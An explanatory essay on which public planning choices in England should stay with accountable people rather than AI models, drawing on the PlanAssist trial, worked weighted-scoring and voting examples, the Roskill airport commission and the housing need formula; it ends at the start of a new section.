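# Which choices public planners should not delegate to AI models, even when the choices can be formalised

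## How models enter public planning and what delegating a choice means

In public planning, public bodies decide in advance how they will use land, money and legal powers. They decide, for example, which fields can be used for housing, where a flood wall goes, which school closes and how many beds a hospital keeps. The resulting public plan can be a document covering a whole district for fifteen years or a decision on a single site. It binds people who never agreed to it, including those it leaves worse off.

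Public bodies now use AI models in parts of public planning and could use them in more. Planners can formalise many of the choices in a plan by stating them as rules, formulas or objectives exact enough for a machine to carry out. They delegate a choice when they let the machine make it and its output stands unless someone intervenes. A reserved choice is one that an accountable person or elected body must make, whatever a model could do. England is a good place to observe which choices are delegated and which are reserved, because its government is testing an AI tool on planning applications and intends to offer it to every council by the end of 2027.

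### Who normally decides

Most building proposals in England go to the local planning authority, usually the council, of which there are 317. Elected councillors adopt the local plan, which sets out what can be built where. A committee of councillors decides some individual applications, and salaried planning officers decide the rest under powers the council has delegated to them. Applicants who are refused can appeal to an inspector from the national Planning Inspectorate. Others decide on schools, hospitals and flood defences, though they are mostly a similar mix of elected bodies and officials.

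Each council used to decide for itself which planning applications went to committee and which to officers. In a ministerial statement of March 2026, UK Parliament's *National Scheme of Delegation* (2026), the government called the committees' role vital but wanted them to concentrate on applications that need councillors' input. A national scheme took effect on 31 October. Planning therefore already involves delegation, from councillors to officers. Because a council can hold an officer to account afterwards but not a model, some person has to answer for letting the model's output stand. Whether the law allows a council to delegate to a model at all is a separate question.

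### Three kinds of model

An optimiser searches for the option that scores best on an objective function, the quantity someone has set it to maximise or minimise. Suppose a flood authority has a fixed budget *B* and twenty possible schemes, each with a cost *c* and an expected benefit *b* in damage avoided. Once a person has decided what counts as *b*, the optimiser can search mechanically for the set of schemes with the largest total *b* whose total *c* stays within *B*, or rank the schemes by *b* per pound.

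A predictive model uses past records to estimate how likely an event is. Lepone (2026), in *New AI tool could help councils flag risks in social housing*, reported that authorities in Cambridge are developing one to help direct maintenance work for social tenants. Such a model gives each home a score, but someone must still choose the threshold, the score at which a prediction triggers an action such as sending an inspector.

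Language models learn from large amounts of text and can read and draft documents. Extract, a tool that the government's Incubator for AI built with Google's Gemini model, turns old planning documents and maps, some with handwritten notes, into structured data. In June 2026, *Extract is here*, by the digital team at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG Digital), announced that every planning authority in England could use the tool free. A government press release from the same week, *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026), followed trials in 20 authorities and said the tool was expected to save the average council around 255 of more than 500 hours. Google DeepMind has described this as a yearly figure. If so, the saving across 317 authorities would be about 81,000 hours, roughly a third of the 250,000 hours a year that the government estimates officers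 spend checking such documents by hand.

The three kinds of model differ in how easily an outsider can see what they have weighed. An optimiser's weights, the numbers that set how much each aim counts against the others, are in a file that anyone with access can read. A language model may draft a sentence concluding that a neighbour's loss of light is limited and that the benefit of the extension outweighs it. That conclusion also involves weighing, but no one set a number for it, so there is none to inspect.

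### The steps of a plan, and where defaults settle them

A plan passes through roughly nine steps, though in practice planners return to earlier ones. Each step requires someone to make a choice, but a default setting in software can determine the outcome before they do. The defaults in the table are illustrative.

| Step | What someone has to choose | A default that could settle it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
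| Framing the problem | What is wrong, and which remedies count as options | The search tool returns only remedies with published evaluations |
| Setting goals | Which outcomes matter | The template has rows for cost and travel time and no others |
| Weighting goals | How much one goal counts against another | The software gives every goal the same weight |
| Choosing data | Which records to use and how to clean them | Every record counts once, repeats included |
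| Predicting | How far ahead to look, and what score triggers action | The package flags any probability above 0.5 |
| Ranking | How to order the options and how many to show | The screen shows the top five |
| Hearing objections | Whose comments count, and how to group them | The summary merges letters that look alike |
| Deciding | Whether to approve, attach conditions or refuse | The form opens with a recommendation already in it |
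| Enforcing | Which breaches to pursue | The case list puts the newest complaint on top |

Officials now use models even at the framing step. Policy Atlas, a tool from the British innovation charity Nesta, finds and summarises policy evidence from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots that included 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care, and considers how such a tool might help officials scope their options. An official who starts from a list of well-evidenced options will probably do better than one who starts from nothing. But the list may omit a remedy that nobody has yet evaluated, which would exclude it without anyone deciding to reject it.

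Planners can delegate a choice just by leaving a model's default weights unchanged. Suppose a health board is comparing two sites for a clinic, each scored out of ten. Site A gets 8 for cost and 4 for ease of access, and site B gets 5 and 6. With equal weights, A wins by 6.0 to 5.5. If access counts for 0.7 and cost for 0.3, B wins by 5.7 to 5.2. If the default weights are equal and the board doesn't change them, it has chosen A, though its minutes may not record that anyone decided cost and access matter equally.

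There is evidence of large effects at the data step. *Improving the Accuracy of Housing Supply Data from Planning Applications* (Badii, Datta and Kulka, 2026) uses about 19 million applications from 400 authorities to count the homes that developers had proposed. One development often generates several applications, and failing to group them overcounts homes by around 46%. Of 4.7 million application descriptions that appeared to propose new housing, only 2.3 million related to unique new supply. The ministry's published figures were on average 42.6% above the paper's estimates, partly because the two series treat repeat applications differently. Counting every application may be sensible for measuring officers' workload, but a council that uses the same count to forecast housing supply will expect far more homes than are on the way. It may release less land as a result, without anyone having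 decided that it should.

Official figures for the number of planning applications in England differ, presumably because they count different things. The government's June press release gave around 350,000 a year, while in November MHCLG Digital's *Data-driven development management* (2026) gave more than 500,000. According to the November post, the ministry was consulting on England's first mandatory data standard for applications, which would fix what information applicants must supply and how it is structured. Such a standard would bring some of these choices into the open, since people can argue over a consultation document in a way they cannot argue over conventions built into a spreadsheet. It would also apply the same choices everywhere, and any tool that relies only on the standard's fields will miss whatever they leave out.

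Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), an account by a firm that advises applicants, cautions that a gap in a dataset does not prove that no restriction exists. A tree may have legal protection that nobody has yet digitised. Software that treats "no entry" as "no constraint" in effect decides that the tree is unprotected, and its result will look like any other finding of no constraint.

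### Can it, can it well, and may it

Arguments about AI in planning often conflate three questions that can easily have different answers: whether anyone can formalise a choice, whether a model can make it well, and whether a model should be allowed to make it.

The rule "close the primary school with the highest running cost per pupil" takes one line to formalise, and a spreadsheet can apply it without error. It is much less clear that the rule leads to a good choice, which would also depend on future births, bus routes and how the village uses the building at weekends. A better model could take all of those into account. Parents could still hold that people they can question and vote out should make the decision, and making the model more accurate would not resolve that objection. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum claimed in the 1970s that people should not give computers certain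 tasks, even ones the computers could do.

Nobody could write down exact rules for reading a faded 1970s map with notes in the margin, but language models do it usefully. Hardly anyone thinks a resident has a right to have a human read the map, provided someone checks the result. Ease of formalising is therefore a poor guide to what a model may do, since some tasks that are hard to formalise can be delegated and some choices that are easy to formalise should not be.

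The need to formalise a choice is now a weaker barrier to delegating it. To delegate a choice to an optimiser, a planner first had to write down the objective, which others could then dispute. A planner can now give a language model the same choice in a sentence of ordinary English and get a fluent answer without anyone having stated the objective or how its parts are weighted.

### Four degrees of delegation

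Many arrangements are possible between an AI that only advises and one that decides. A practical way to tell where an arrangement falls in this range is to ask what happens if the responsible person does nothing.

When a model *advises*, it supplies facts or estimates, such as a list of the policies that apply to a site. If the officer does nothing, there is no decision or proposal. When it *drafts a recommendation*, it supplies an answer with reasons, but the answer has no effect until someone adopts it. When it *decides unless overruled*, its answer takes effect after a set time or by default unless the officer stops it. When it *decides alone*, its answer takes effect before anyone can step in, though a court or an appeal may undo it later.

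By the definition above, delegation begins when a model decides unless overruled, so drafting a recommendation doesn't count. In practice, one tool can do both, because it makes many choices. Suppose a model drafts a report that an officer must approve. The model only recommends the final yes or no. But if it leaves a relevant policy out of the draft, that omission stands unless the officer notices it, so the model has decided, unless overruled, which policies matter. Urbanist Architecture similarly says that a report can look "reassuringly complete" when it leaves out constraints.

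### PlanAssist

The most developed English example is PlanAssist, which handles householder applications, or requests by people to extend or alter their own homes. The government called it Augmented Planning Decisions until October 2026. The ministry is funding it through an £8.2 million contract with Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty.

Larter and Thacker (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, describe how PlanAssist handles a typical application. The tool first extracts the key facts about the site and flags gaps in what the applicant sent. It then identifies the relevant national and local policies and makes a preliminary assessment of whether the proposal complies, with citations for the officer to verify. It also summarises the main objections in the consultation letters. Finally, it drafts the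 officer's report, including the rationale and any conditions to attach. Maltby and Leow (2026), writing from Faculty's side in *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*, add that the tool recommends that the officer accept the application, accept it with conditions, or decline it. The officer can see the information behind each piece of analysis and can amend or overrule the result. As described, PlanAssist's role is to draft a recommendation.

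Testing began in May 2026 with three volunteer councils: Barnet, Camden and Dorset. In June the ministry expected to add nine more if the tool proved useful. In October the government added twelve: Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. They join in three groups during a twelve-month trial on live applications. Use will be voluntary, and the plan to offer the tool to all councils by the end of 2027 depends on further testing. A twelve-month trial starting in autumn 2026 ends only weeks before that deadline, which leaves little time to consider a disappointing result. The London Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) announced in late November that the Assembly's planning committee is running its own investigation.

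The headline result so far is a 58% cut in time, but sources describe it differently. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports a cut of "up to 58%" in householder assessment times. According to Urbanist Architecture, the government reported a 58% cut in time spent on "key planning tasks", and Google described it as a fall in the average officer time that householder assessment takes. An average cut of 58% is a stronger claim than a cut of up to 58%, and the figure comes from the tool's builder and its funder after early testing. On any of these readings, it measures officers' working time on the assessment, not how long a homeowner waits. If an officer spends five hours on a case that takes eight weeks from start to finish (invented figures), a 58% cut frees just under three hours. The homeowner's wait shrinks only to the extent that the queue for officers'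 time was causing it. A full account would also subtract the time officers spend checking and correcting drafts.

The government aims to halve processing from eight weeks to four. *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2025), the tender notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, excludes from its time targets whatever the software cannot affect, including the statutory 21-day consultation, site visits and committee scheduling, so a homeowner might wait longer than four weeks even if the tool hits its target. The government also says that householder applications make up nearly 70% of all applications. In the tender, 69% is the share of a broader category that includes advertisements, changes of use and listed building consents as well, so the share that PlanAssist now covers is probably smaller.

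MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) says that balancing competing considerations and weighing the impact on people's homes "all remains with the officer, and that will not change". The same post gives the long-term goal as "near instant processing for routine decisions". The department's tender refers to "near-instant decisions" and lists "planning balance evaluation" among the processes the software should assist. The planning balance is that same weighing, of a scheme's benefits against its harms. An officer using such a tool keeps the right to weigh them but may start from an assessment the software has already produced.

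The promise and the goal can both hold if "processing" means only the paperwork, and the officer then takes as long as the case needs. Decisions would then be quicker than now but nowhere near instant. Both can also hold if some applications leave nothing to weigh, such as a small rear extension that meets every policy and has drawn no objection by the time the consultation closes. Such cases surely exist, but somebody has to identify them, and an unusual case can look routine until someone notices what is odd about it. PlanAssist already triages applications as they come in. If near-instant treatment ever depends on that sorting, the choice for officers to guard most closely will be which cases to mark as routine, because an officer who has seconds to approve a case is unlikely to weigh it again.

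## Choosing goals, weights and whose losses count

Before a model can rank options, someone has to decide which outcomes count as goals, how to measure them and how much each one matters. Planners often combine these decisions by weighted scoring, as in the earlier choice between two clinic sites. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, so anyone can see which parts of an answer come from evidence and which come from the judgments of whoever set up the calculation.

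### A flood scheme that depends on the weights

To score an option, a planner first converts its performance on each criterion to a common scale, usually from 0 for the worst option on the list to 1 for the best. The planner then multiplies each scaled value by that criterion's weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × value₁) + (weight₂ × value₂) + (weight₃ × value₃) + …

The weights add up to 1. Take an invented town that can afford only one of three flood schemes.

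| Scheme | Damage avoided | Homes protected | Habitat gained | Scaled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £50m | 400 | 0 hectares | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | £38m | 900 | 20 hectares | 0.4, 1, 0.25 |
| C | £30m | 600 | 80 hectares | 0, 0.4, 1 |

B's value for damage is 0.4 because £38m lies 8/20 of the way from the worst figure, £30m, to the best, £50m. With weights of 0.6 for damage, 0.2 for homes and 0.2 for habitat, B scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.49. The same sum for other schemes and weights gives these results:

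| Weights (damage, homes, habitat) | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.28 | A |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | B |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.68 | C |
| 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | 0.520 | 0.538 | 0.312 | B |

Each of the three schemes ranks first under weights that a reasonable person could defend, with the same engineering estimates in every case. A more accurate flood model would therefore not settle the choice. Evidence alone can rule out a scheme only when another does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one, and that isn't true of any of these three.

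Suppose the council uses the weights in the last row, and then C drops out because a landowner refuses to sell. C had come last, so losing it should not affect the choice between A and B. But the software rescales the scores of the remaining options. A is now the best on damage and the worst on the other two criteria, so it scores 0.52. B is the worst on damage and the best on the other two, so it scores 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.48, and A wins.

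The reversal happens because the meaning of a weight depends on the range it applies to. With C on the list, the weights imply that protecting one more home is worth about £21,500 of avoided damage and that a hectare of habitat is worth about £96,000. Without C, the ranges shrink, and the same weights imply about £12,900 and £231,000. Removing C therefore changes the values applied to homes and habitat without the council knowing it. An analyst can prevent this by fixing the scales in advance, but weights alone do not record what a council values. The council would do better to approve the exchange rates, in pounds per home and pounds per hectare, and let the analyst work out the weights.

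Adding up the weighted scores is also a choice. Suppose engineers propose a scheme D that avoids £38.8m of damage, protects 620 homes and creates 35 hectares of habitat. It scores about 0.44 on each criterion, so its total is about 0.44 whatever the weights. For every set of weights, at least one of A, B and C scores higher, so D never ranks first, even though none of them beats it on all three criteria. A council might well want a scheme that does fairly well on everything, but no weights in a simple sum can represent that preference.

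Analysts often respond to doubts about weights by varying them to see how often the winner changes. If every possible set of weights counted equally, A would win with about 23% of them, B with 44% and C with 34%. Treating all weights as equally plausible is also a value judgement, so the larger share does not by itself make B the safe choice. The test is most useful when one option wins under almost all weights, because the council can then stop arguing about them.

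The criteria need as much scrutiny as the weights. Scheme A prevents £125,000 of damage per home protected, and Scheme B about £42,000. If most of the damage is to houses, A probably protects more expensive homes. Measuring damage in pounds then favours people with expensive property, a preference few councillors would openly vote for.

### The Roskill Commission and London's third airport

Cost-benefit analysis is a weighted score in which the weights are prices. Analysts convert every effect they can into money, discount future sums to a common year, and look for the option with the greatest net benefit or the lowest total cost.

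In 1968 the British government asked a commission led by a High Court judge, Eustace Roskill, when London would need a four-runway third airport and where to put it. The commissioners cut a list of about 80 sites to four, three inland and one at Foulness on the Essex coast. *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (Adams, 1993) describes the resulting study as the largest cost-benefit analysis up to that time. In his covering letter, printed in full in Hansard (1970), the official record of Parliament, Roskill recommended Cublington in rural Buckinghamshire. One commissioner, the planner Colin Buchanan, dissented and recommended Foulness.

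The analysis found Foulness more expensive, but by a small share of the total. In a Lords debate in Hansard (1971), Lord Silkin put the difference at £100m on a scheme costing about £5,400m, with a margin of error of some £50m. Two months later the trade secretary, John Davies, gave MPs a figure of about £150m, discounted to 1982. On Silkin's figures, £71m of the £100m was extra cost to travellers. Giving that cost no weight would have reduced the difference to £29m, well within the margin of error.

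Lord Dowding pointed out in the same debate that the sum also left out regional planning. Buchanan believed that an airport at Foulness would bring work to poor districts east of London, and Dowding had seen an estimate that this benefit would cut the site's cost penalty by £100m. He did not say whose estimate it was, so it is weak evidence that Foulness was as cheap as Cublington. But if the commissioners had accepted a figure close to it, the ranking might have changed even if every cost already in the sum stayed the same.

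The commissioners judged that Foulness "may be preferable" on planning grounds, as Lord Molson reminded peers (Hansard, 1971). They rejected it mainly because it would be hard for passengers and freight to reach. Molson found this absurd because the commission's own figures put the journey from King's Cross at 39 minutes to Cublington and 44 to Foulness. But he compared journeys from only one London station, and Foulness was much less convenient for anyone coming from the Midlands.

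Buchanan objected on different grounds. A parliamentary briefing, *Aviation proposals for airport Thames Estuary* (2013), quotes his view that an airport at any of the inland sites would be "nothing less than an environmental disaster". He thought Cublington was the worst site because it lay across the open country between London and Birmingham. The Buchanan Report's appendix on traffic in towns, *Cost-benefit analysis and accessibility and environment* (1963), had already suggested handling such losses by fixing an environmental standard, then asking how much access a given sum of money can buy. In the flood example, if the town insisted on at least 20 hectares of new habitat, that would rule out Scheme A, however much damage it avoided and whatever the weights.

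The government chose Foulness in April 1971. Davies did not dispute the commission's calculations, but told MPs that environmental and planning considerations were "of paramount importance" and that it was "worth paying the price" to avoid irreversible damage inland (Hansard, 1971). Ministers and commissioners roughly agreed on how much more Foulness would cost, but not on whether to pay it. They also differed on some facts, because Davies expected fast transport links and limits on flights elsewhere to make Foulness viable.

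Accountable people did not necessarily make the decision carefully or fairly. Needham reports in *Maplin* that the prime minister, Edward Heath, had "very clear ideas" about what to do before he read the report, and that Treasury officials preferred Cublington. Cublington's opponents were well organised and had strong support in Parliament. A Cabinet can also leave people out, as a formula can. One MP complained to Davies that the local councils had welcomed an airport at Foulness but nobody had consulted the residents.

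Anthony Crosland, who as a minister had helped set up the commission, thought both sides were arguing about the wrong question. In the Commons debate in Hansard (1971), he objected that the commissioners had chosen their shortlist before working out when London would need the runways. They had therefore considered only sites with room for four, although their own best forecast showed no need for a third runway until 1995. A Labour government cancelled the Foulness project, by then called Maplin, in 1974. The commission had forecast 56.6 million passengers at London's airports in 1980, and Needham gives the outcome as 40 million. An error that large in the case for building any airport probably mattered more than the difference in cost between the sites.

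The commission still has defenders, including the economist John Kay, who believes it found the right answer. In an earlier article, *London's new airport held to ransom by folly*, he also argues that the commissioners used cost-benefit analysis to organise the evidence, not to make the decision. His defence of the method is more persuasive than his defence of the answer. Because the commissioners had published a figure, Parliament could see roughly what it was paying to spare the inland sites. Whether Cublington was the right choice depends on how much those places were worth keeping, which the calculation could not determine.

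### How prices decide whose losses count

The commission's most ridiculed figure was £50,000 for the Norman church at Stewkley, near Cublington. Adams explains that this was the building's fire insurance value. An insurer's likely payout has a clear source, but it measures little of what the parish would lose.

A less famous adjustment had more influence on whose losses counted. The commission's researchers asked householders how much money would compensate them for having to move, and a significant proportion implied that no sum would. Adams quotes the economist David Pearce as saying that the analysts cut these answers off "at some arbitrary level". Suppose nine of ten households would move for £5,000 each and the tenth refuses any price. The method cannot use that refusal, so the analyst chooses a figure for the household that feels the loss most. Entering £20,000 makes the total loss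 £65,000, while entering £1m makes it £1,045,000.

Analysts can avoid infinite answers by asking what people would pay to prevent a loss instead of what they would accept as compensation. Adams compares the two questions to a smoker and a non-smoker sharing a railway compartment. The non-smoker must pay for clean air if the railway allows smoking, and the smoker must pay for permission if it doesn't. The smoke is equally unpleasant in both cases, but the sums differ because what people can pay depends on their budgets, while what they might demand does not. Choosing the question therefore means choosing who holds the right initially. Asking residents what they would pay to keep their village quiet assumes that the developer has the right to make noise.

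Pricing travel time raises a similar problem. Transport economists distinguish "behavioural" values, based on what travellers would pay to save an hour, from "equity" values, which are the same for everyone. *Consistent CBA framework* (1999) recommended behavioural values because equity values do not fit the logic of cost-benefit analysis. Using behavioural values may be good economics, but richer travellers will generally pay more to save an hour, so a road that serves them will look more valuable than an identical one that serves the poor.

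Some later appraisals make these choices easier to see. *Further review and sensitivities report*, on airport capacity in south-east England, gives one total for society as a whole and another that excludes direct effects on airports and airlines. A new north-west runway at Heathrow ranked first on both, so readers could tell that this choice of whose gains to count had not decided the ranking. A transport appraisal in Bath & North East Somerset Council's *Appendix J Hicks Gate economic assessment tables* reports a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.51 for one option. A note below the figure warns planners not to base a decision on the analysis alone when they cannot give some effects a monetary value. Software that extracts only the ratio to rank schemes would omit this warning.

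### England's 2020 housing formula

A simple, public formula can also cause a dispute. England's government uses what it calls the standard method to estimate how many homes each area needs every year. The version used from 2018 began with projected growth in households, raised the figure where house prices were high relative to earnings, and capped the increase. Pheasant lists these three steps in *Meeting a 35% uplift in Housing Need for top 20 Cities*. University of Liverpool's *Exploring the calculation of housing need in England* gives the national result as 250,553 homes a year.

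In August 2020 ministers proposed a new version that started from projected growth or 0.5% of existing homes, whichever was higher. It added a second increase where affordability had worsened over ten years and removed the cap. The table applies four versions to an invented district with 50,000 homes and projected growth of 200 households a year. House prices there have been eight times earnings for the past five years, up from six times a decade ago.

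| Version | Starting figure | Adjustment | Homes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use since 2018 | 200 | × 1.25 | 250 |
| Proposed in August 2020 | 250 | × 1.75 | 438 |
| Adopted in December 2020, for the largest urban areas | 200 | × 1.25 × 1.35 | 338 |
| Adopted in December 2024 | 400 | × 1.57 | 628 |

The district and its housing problems are the same in every row. The rows differ in how much the people who wrote the formula wanted existing size, prices and city status to count.

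The proposal was heavily criticised. It appeared in the same month that a government algorithm for grading school exams failed, and critics called it the "mutant algorithm" (Spry and Haynes, 2020). MPs from the governing party objected to large increases in suburbs and rural counties. Landmark Chambers' *Current development plan issues* reports that the housing secretary, Robert Jenrick, had earlier said he wanted a formula that encouraged more building in urban areas. The results therefore fitted poorly with the government's own aims. The ministry replied in *Local housing need* (MHCLG, 2020) that the numbers were a guide for councils, not targets.

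In December 2020 the government dropped the new version and kept the old one. Dunton's *MHCLG drops plans for new algorithm method to calculate housing need* reports that ministers added 35% to the figures for London and England's 19 other most populated cities and urban areas. Savills' *Housing Need and Delivery* lists their reasons for favouring cities as using existing infrastructure, building on previously developed land and reducing high-carbon travel, but none of these implies 35% rather than 25% or 50%. London's figure rose to 93,579 homes a year. Turley (2020) notes that the city had delivered 41,700 in the previous year, its highest total in at least three decades. Because the stated "need" is more than twice that total, it looks more like a goal than a measurement.

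*The #Planoraks 2020*, a planning-law blog, protested that the formula was not an algorithm, "still less a mutant one". It was an algorithm in the ordinary sense, a fixed series of steps, but the blog had a point, because nothing was hidden and anyone with a spreadsheet could check the results. People objected to where the homes would go. Publishing a formula lets people see the values built into it, and they may then disagree with those values.

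The version adopted in December 2024 dropped household projections and the urban uplift. It starts from 0.8% of an area's existing homes. Where house prices have averaged more than five times earnings over five years, it multiplies that figure by 1 + 0.95 × (ratio − 5) ÷ 5. The government had first consulted on starting the adjustment at a ratio of four, with a multiplier of 0.6. The change left the national total at about 370,000 homes a year but shifted some of them towards areas with higher ratios. For an area with a ratio of 12, the adjustment rose from 2.20 to 2.33, while for one with a ratio of five it fell from 1.15 to 1. Ministers can defend that shift as a response to high prices, but they could not have derived it from the housing data alone.

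### Problems with no definitive formulation

Crosland's complaint about the airport illustrates a more general difficulty. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber argued that planning problems are "wicked", by which they meant hard to pin down, not morally bad. Unlike a chess problem, which can be stated completely and whose solver knows when it is solved, a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because how people describe it depends on which solutions they have in mind.

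Someone who describes overcrowding at Heathrow as a shortage of runways will look for a site for a new runway, someone who describes it as too many small aircraft will look at landing charges, and someone who sees too much noise in west London may want fewer flights. Each description calls for different data and a different objective function, and data gathered under one will not show that another was wrong. Rittel and Webber added that such problems have no natural stopping point and that planners cannot experiment freely, since every large project changes people's lives and is hard to undo.

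The argument does not apply to the many planning tasks that are not wicked, such as timing traffic lights once a council has agreed what they are for. A language model can also help with framing, for example by producing ten descriptions of Heathrow's problem in a minute, perhaps including one that officials had missed. But someone then has to choose which description to work with, and if the model makes that choice, it also determines much of the answer.

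### Options with no common scale

Even a council that has agreed on its goals may find that no weighting of them is correct. The philosopher Ruth Chang developed the best-known version of this argument, and Kozlovski (2023) applies it to AI in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*. The argument begins by questioning the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or exactly as good as another.

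Two options may not be equally good even when neither is better. Suppose councillors compare two flood schemes at length, B, which protects more homes, and C, which creates more habitat, and judge that neither is better. If the schemes were equally good, any small improvement to C, such as one more hectare of habitat, would make it better than B. But the councillors may still judge that neither is better, in which case the schemes were not equal to begin with. Chang calls such options "on a par". In her view, people who face them cannot discover the right answer and must commit themselves to one of the values at stake.

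Kozlovski concludes that handing such choices to an AI system would harm people's agency. He says it would be easy to write an algorithm that picks an option, but people would give up the power to shape who they are. He applies the same argument to societies that must choose between helping the worst off and helping those who would benefit most.

One objection is that a best scheme may exist and the councillors may simply be unsure which it is. A small improvement might then fail to sway them because their uncertainty is larger than the improvement, so the test cannot easily distinguish parity from ignorance. Another objection is that the council must choose anyway, and its choice will imply an exchange rate between homes and habitat whether or not the councillors believe in one. This is true, but a rate worked out afterwards describes the choice without giving a reason for it. The weakest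 part of the case is the step from persons to councils. A musician who chooses art over money mostly bears the consequences alone, whereas a council commits residents who voted the other way. The council needs authority to do that, which a theory of value does not supply.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, 2021) argues that designers cannot resolve vague aims such as safety by mathematics alone. It says the vagueness may arise because people lack a fact, because they use a word in different ways, or because the options are impossible to compare. In the flood case, better surveys might settle how much habitat C would create. Residents might have to agree whether a "protected" home is one that floods once in 50 years or once in 200. If B and C still seemed on a par, more modelling would not help, and the council would have to decide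 in public which value to put first. The paper also calls for people affected by a system to have ways to challenge it throughout its life, because a commitment that made sense at the start may stop making sense.

### Learning the weights from people's choices

A defender of automation could accept this and still argue that a model could learn the weights from surveys, past decisions or votes instead of getting them from the programmer. In some ways, this would be better than guesswork by officials.

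In a choice survey, people pick between packages that differ in several features and cost. The analyst finds the weights on the features and cost that best explain their choices. If a feature adds 0.6 to the attractiveness of a package and each extra pound of cost subtracts 0.03, then people on average will pay 0.6 ÷ 0.03 = £20 for the feature. Historic England's *Historic Churches* describes a survey in which more than 4,500 people made over 27,000 such choices, covering repairs, opening hours and community activities. The survey is far better evidence of what churches mean to people than the insurance value of Stewkley.

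Such a survey estimates the average trade-offs that people in the sample make among the features on the form. It does not measure how much they care independently of money. Respondents with less to spend will react more strongly to cost, so the same attachment to a church will produce a lower value in pounds. The payments are also hypothetical, and a survey about repairing churches cannot measure what compensation people would accept for the demolition of one.

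Learning from comparisons can also hide how often people have no preference. For *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) worked with 30 community organisations in Montréal to collect 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces, then used them to adjust an image-generating model towards the images people preferred. In 2,100 judgments between images from the adjusted and original models, residents favoured the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. The adjusted model therefore won 70% of the judgments that expressed a preference, but only a third of all judgments. Neutral answers can mean that two images look the same or that each is good in its own way, and Mushkani argues that cities should treat them as a reason to deliberate. In his separate studies of Montréal streets, structured discussion reduced disagreement on some criteria but not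 on others. Weights measured before a discussion may therefore differ from weights measured after it, and someone has to choose which to use.

Learning weights from past decisions takes less work, because councils already hold the records. But many sets of weights fit the same record. If the invented town once chose B from the three flood schemes, its weights could be any of the 44% of possible sets under which B wins. More decisions would narrow the range, unless the criteria usually moved together. If every scheme that protected more homes also avoided more damage, no one could tell from the records which of the two the council cared about. The model would also learn to neglect whatever the council neglected in the past.

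Governments also change their minds. A Labour government approved Stansted as London's third airport in 1967, a Conservative one chose Foulness in 1971, and a Labour one cancelled it in 1974. Weights fitted to all three decisions would not match the priorities of any of those governments.

### Votes and Arrow's theorem

Voting lets people state their preferences directly, but someone still has to choose the counting rule, and different rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. Suppose 100 residents rank the three flood schemes. Forty prefer A, then B, then C. Thirty-five prefer C, then B, then A. The other 25 prefer B, then C, then A. If the scheme with the most first choices wins, the town builds A. If the top two go to a run-off, B drops out and C beats A by 60 to 40. If the town compares the schemes in pairs, B wins, beating A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35.

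In the early 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no counting rule of a certain kind avoids every such difficulty. His theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. Arrow asked for three further things:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
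- No single person's ranking always prevails.

No rule meets all these conditions. Majority voting on pairs of schemes, for example, can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If three equal groups rank the schemes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides which scheme wins.

The theorem does not show that democracy is impossible or that collective choices are arbitrary. Majority voting meets its conditions when there are only two options. It also works well when voters' preferences line up along a single scale, such as how high to build a wall, because the median voter's choice then beats every other. The theorem also does not cover methods that use how strongly people feel, provided that strength of feeling can be compared between people. That is a large assumption, and it is usually built into scoring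 software without being stated.

Arrow's theorem applies to a committee's voting rule as much as to a computer's, so it gives no support for preferring a council to a model. It does imply that an AI system that "aggregates residents' preferences" must either break one of Arrow's conditions or use information beyond rankings. The system's designers will have chosen which, and residents could reasonably ask them to say what they chose.

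### Estimating a preference and authorising its use

Even if none of these problems arose and a model estimated exactly what every resident wanted, the council would still have to decide what to do with that knowledge.

Some preferences should not count, however accurately a model measures them. If a survey found that residents would pay a lot to keep poorer families out of their street, the council would have no duty to add that sum to the cost of social housing, and good reason not to. Other preferences are missing from the data. Future tenants of unbuilt homes cannot answer a local survey, and people downstream may live in another district. Planners cannot learn from the model's estimate how much these people's interests should count, because they have to decide that before choosing whom to survey.

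Consent is limited too. Someone who ticks a box about church repairs has not agreed to let the council use the answer to close a church. An election or a recorded vote of councillors is different because everyone knows beforehand that it will lead to a decision. Those who lose also know who the people responsible are and when they can try to replace them.

A council can still use learned weights. A model could estimate residents' trade-offs and show which scheme ranks first under each plausible set of weights. Councillors could then adopt one set, or reject them all and impose a fixed standard, as Buchanan suggested, and record their reasons in the minutes. After that, software could safely apply the adopted weights to hundreds of small schemes of the same type, but only councillors should adopt or change the weights. If an option drops off the list or a new kind of loss appears, the software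 should refer the matter back to the councillors instead of rescaling the scores itself.

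## Deciding which errors a plan should risk

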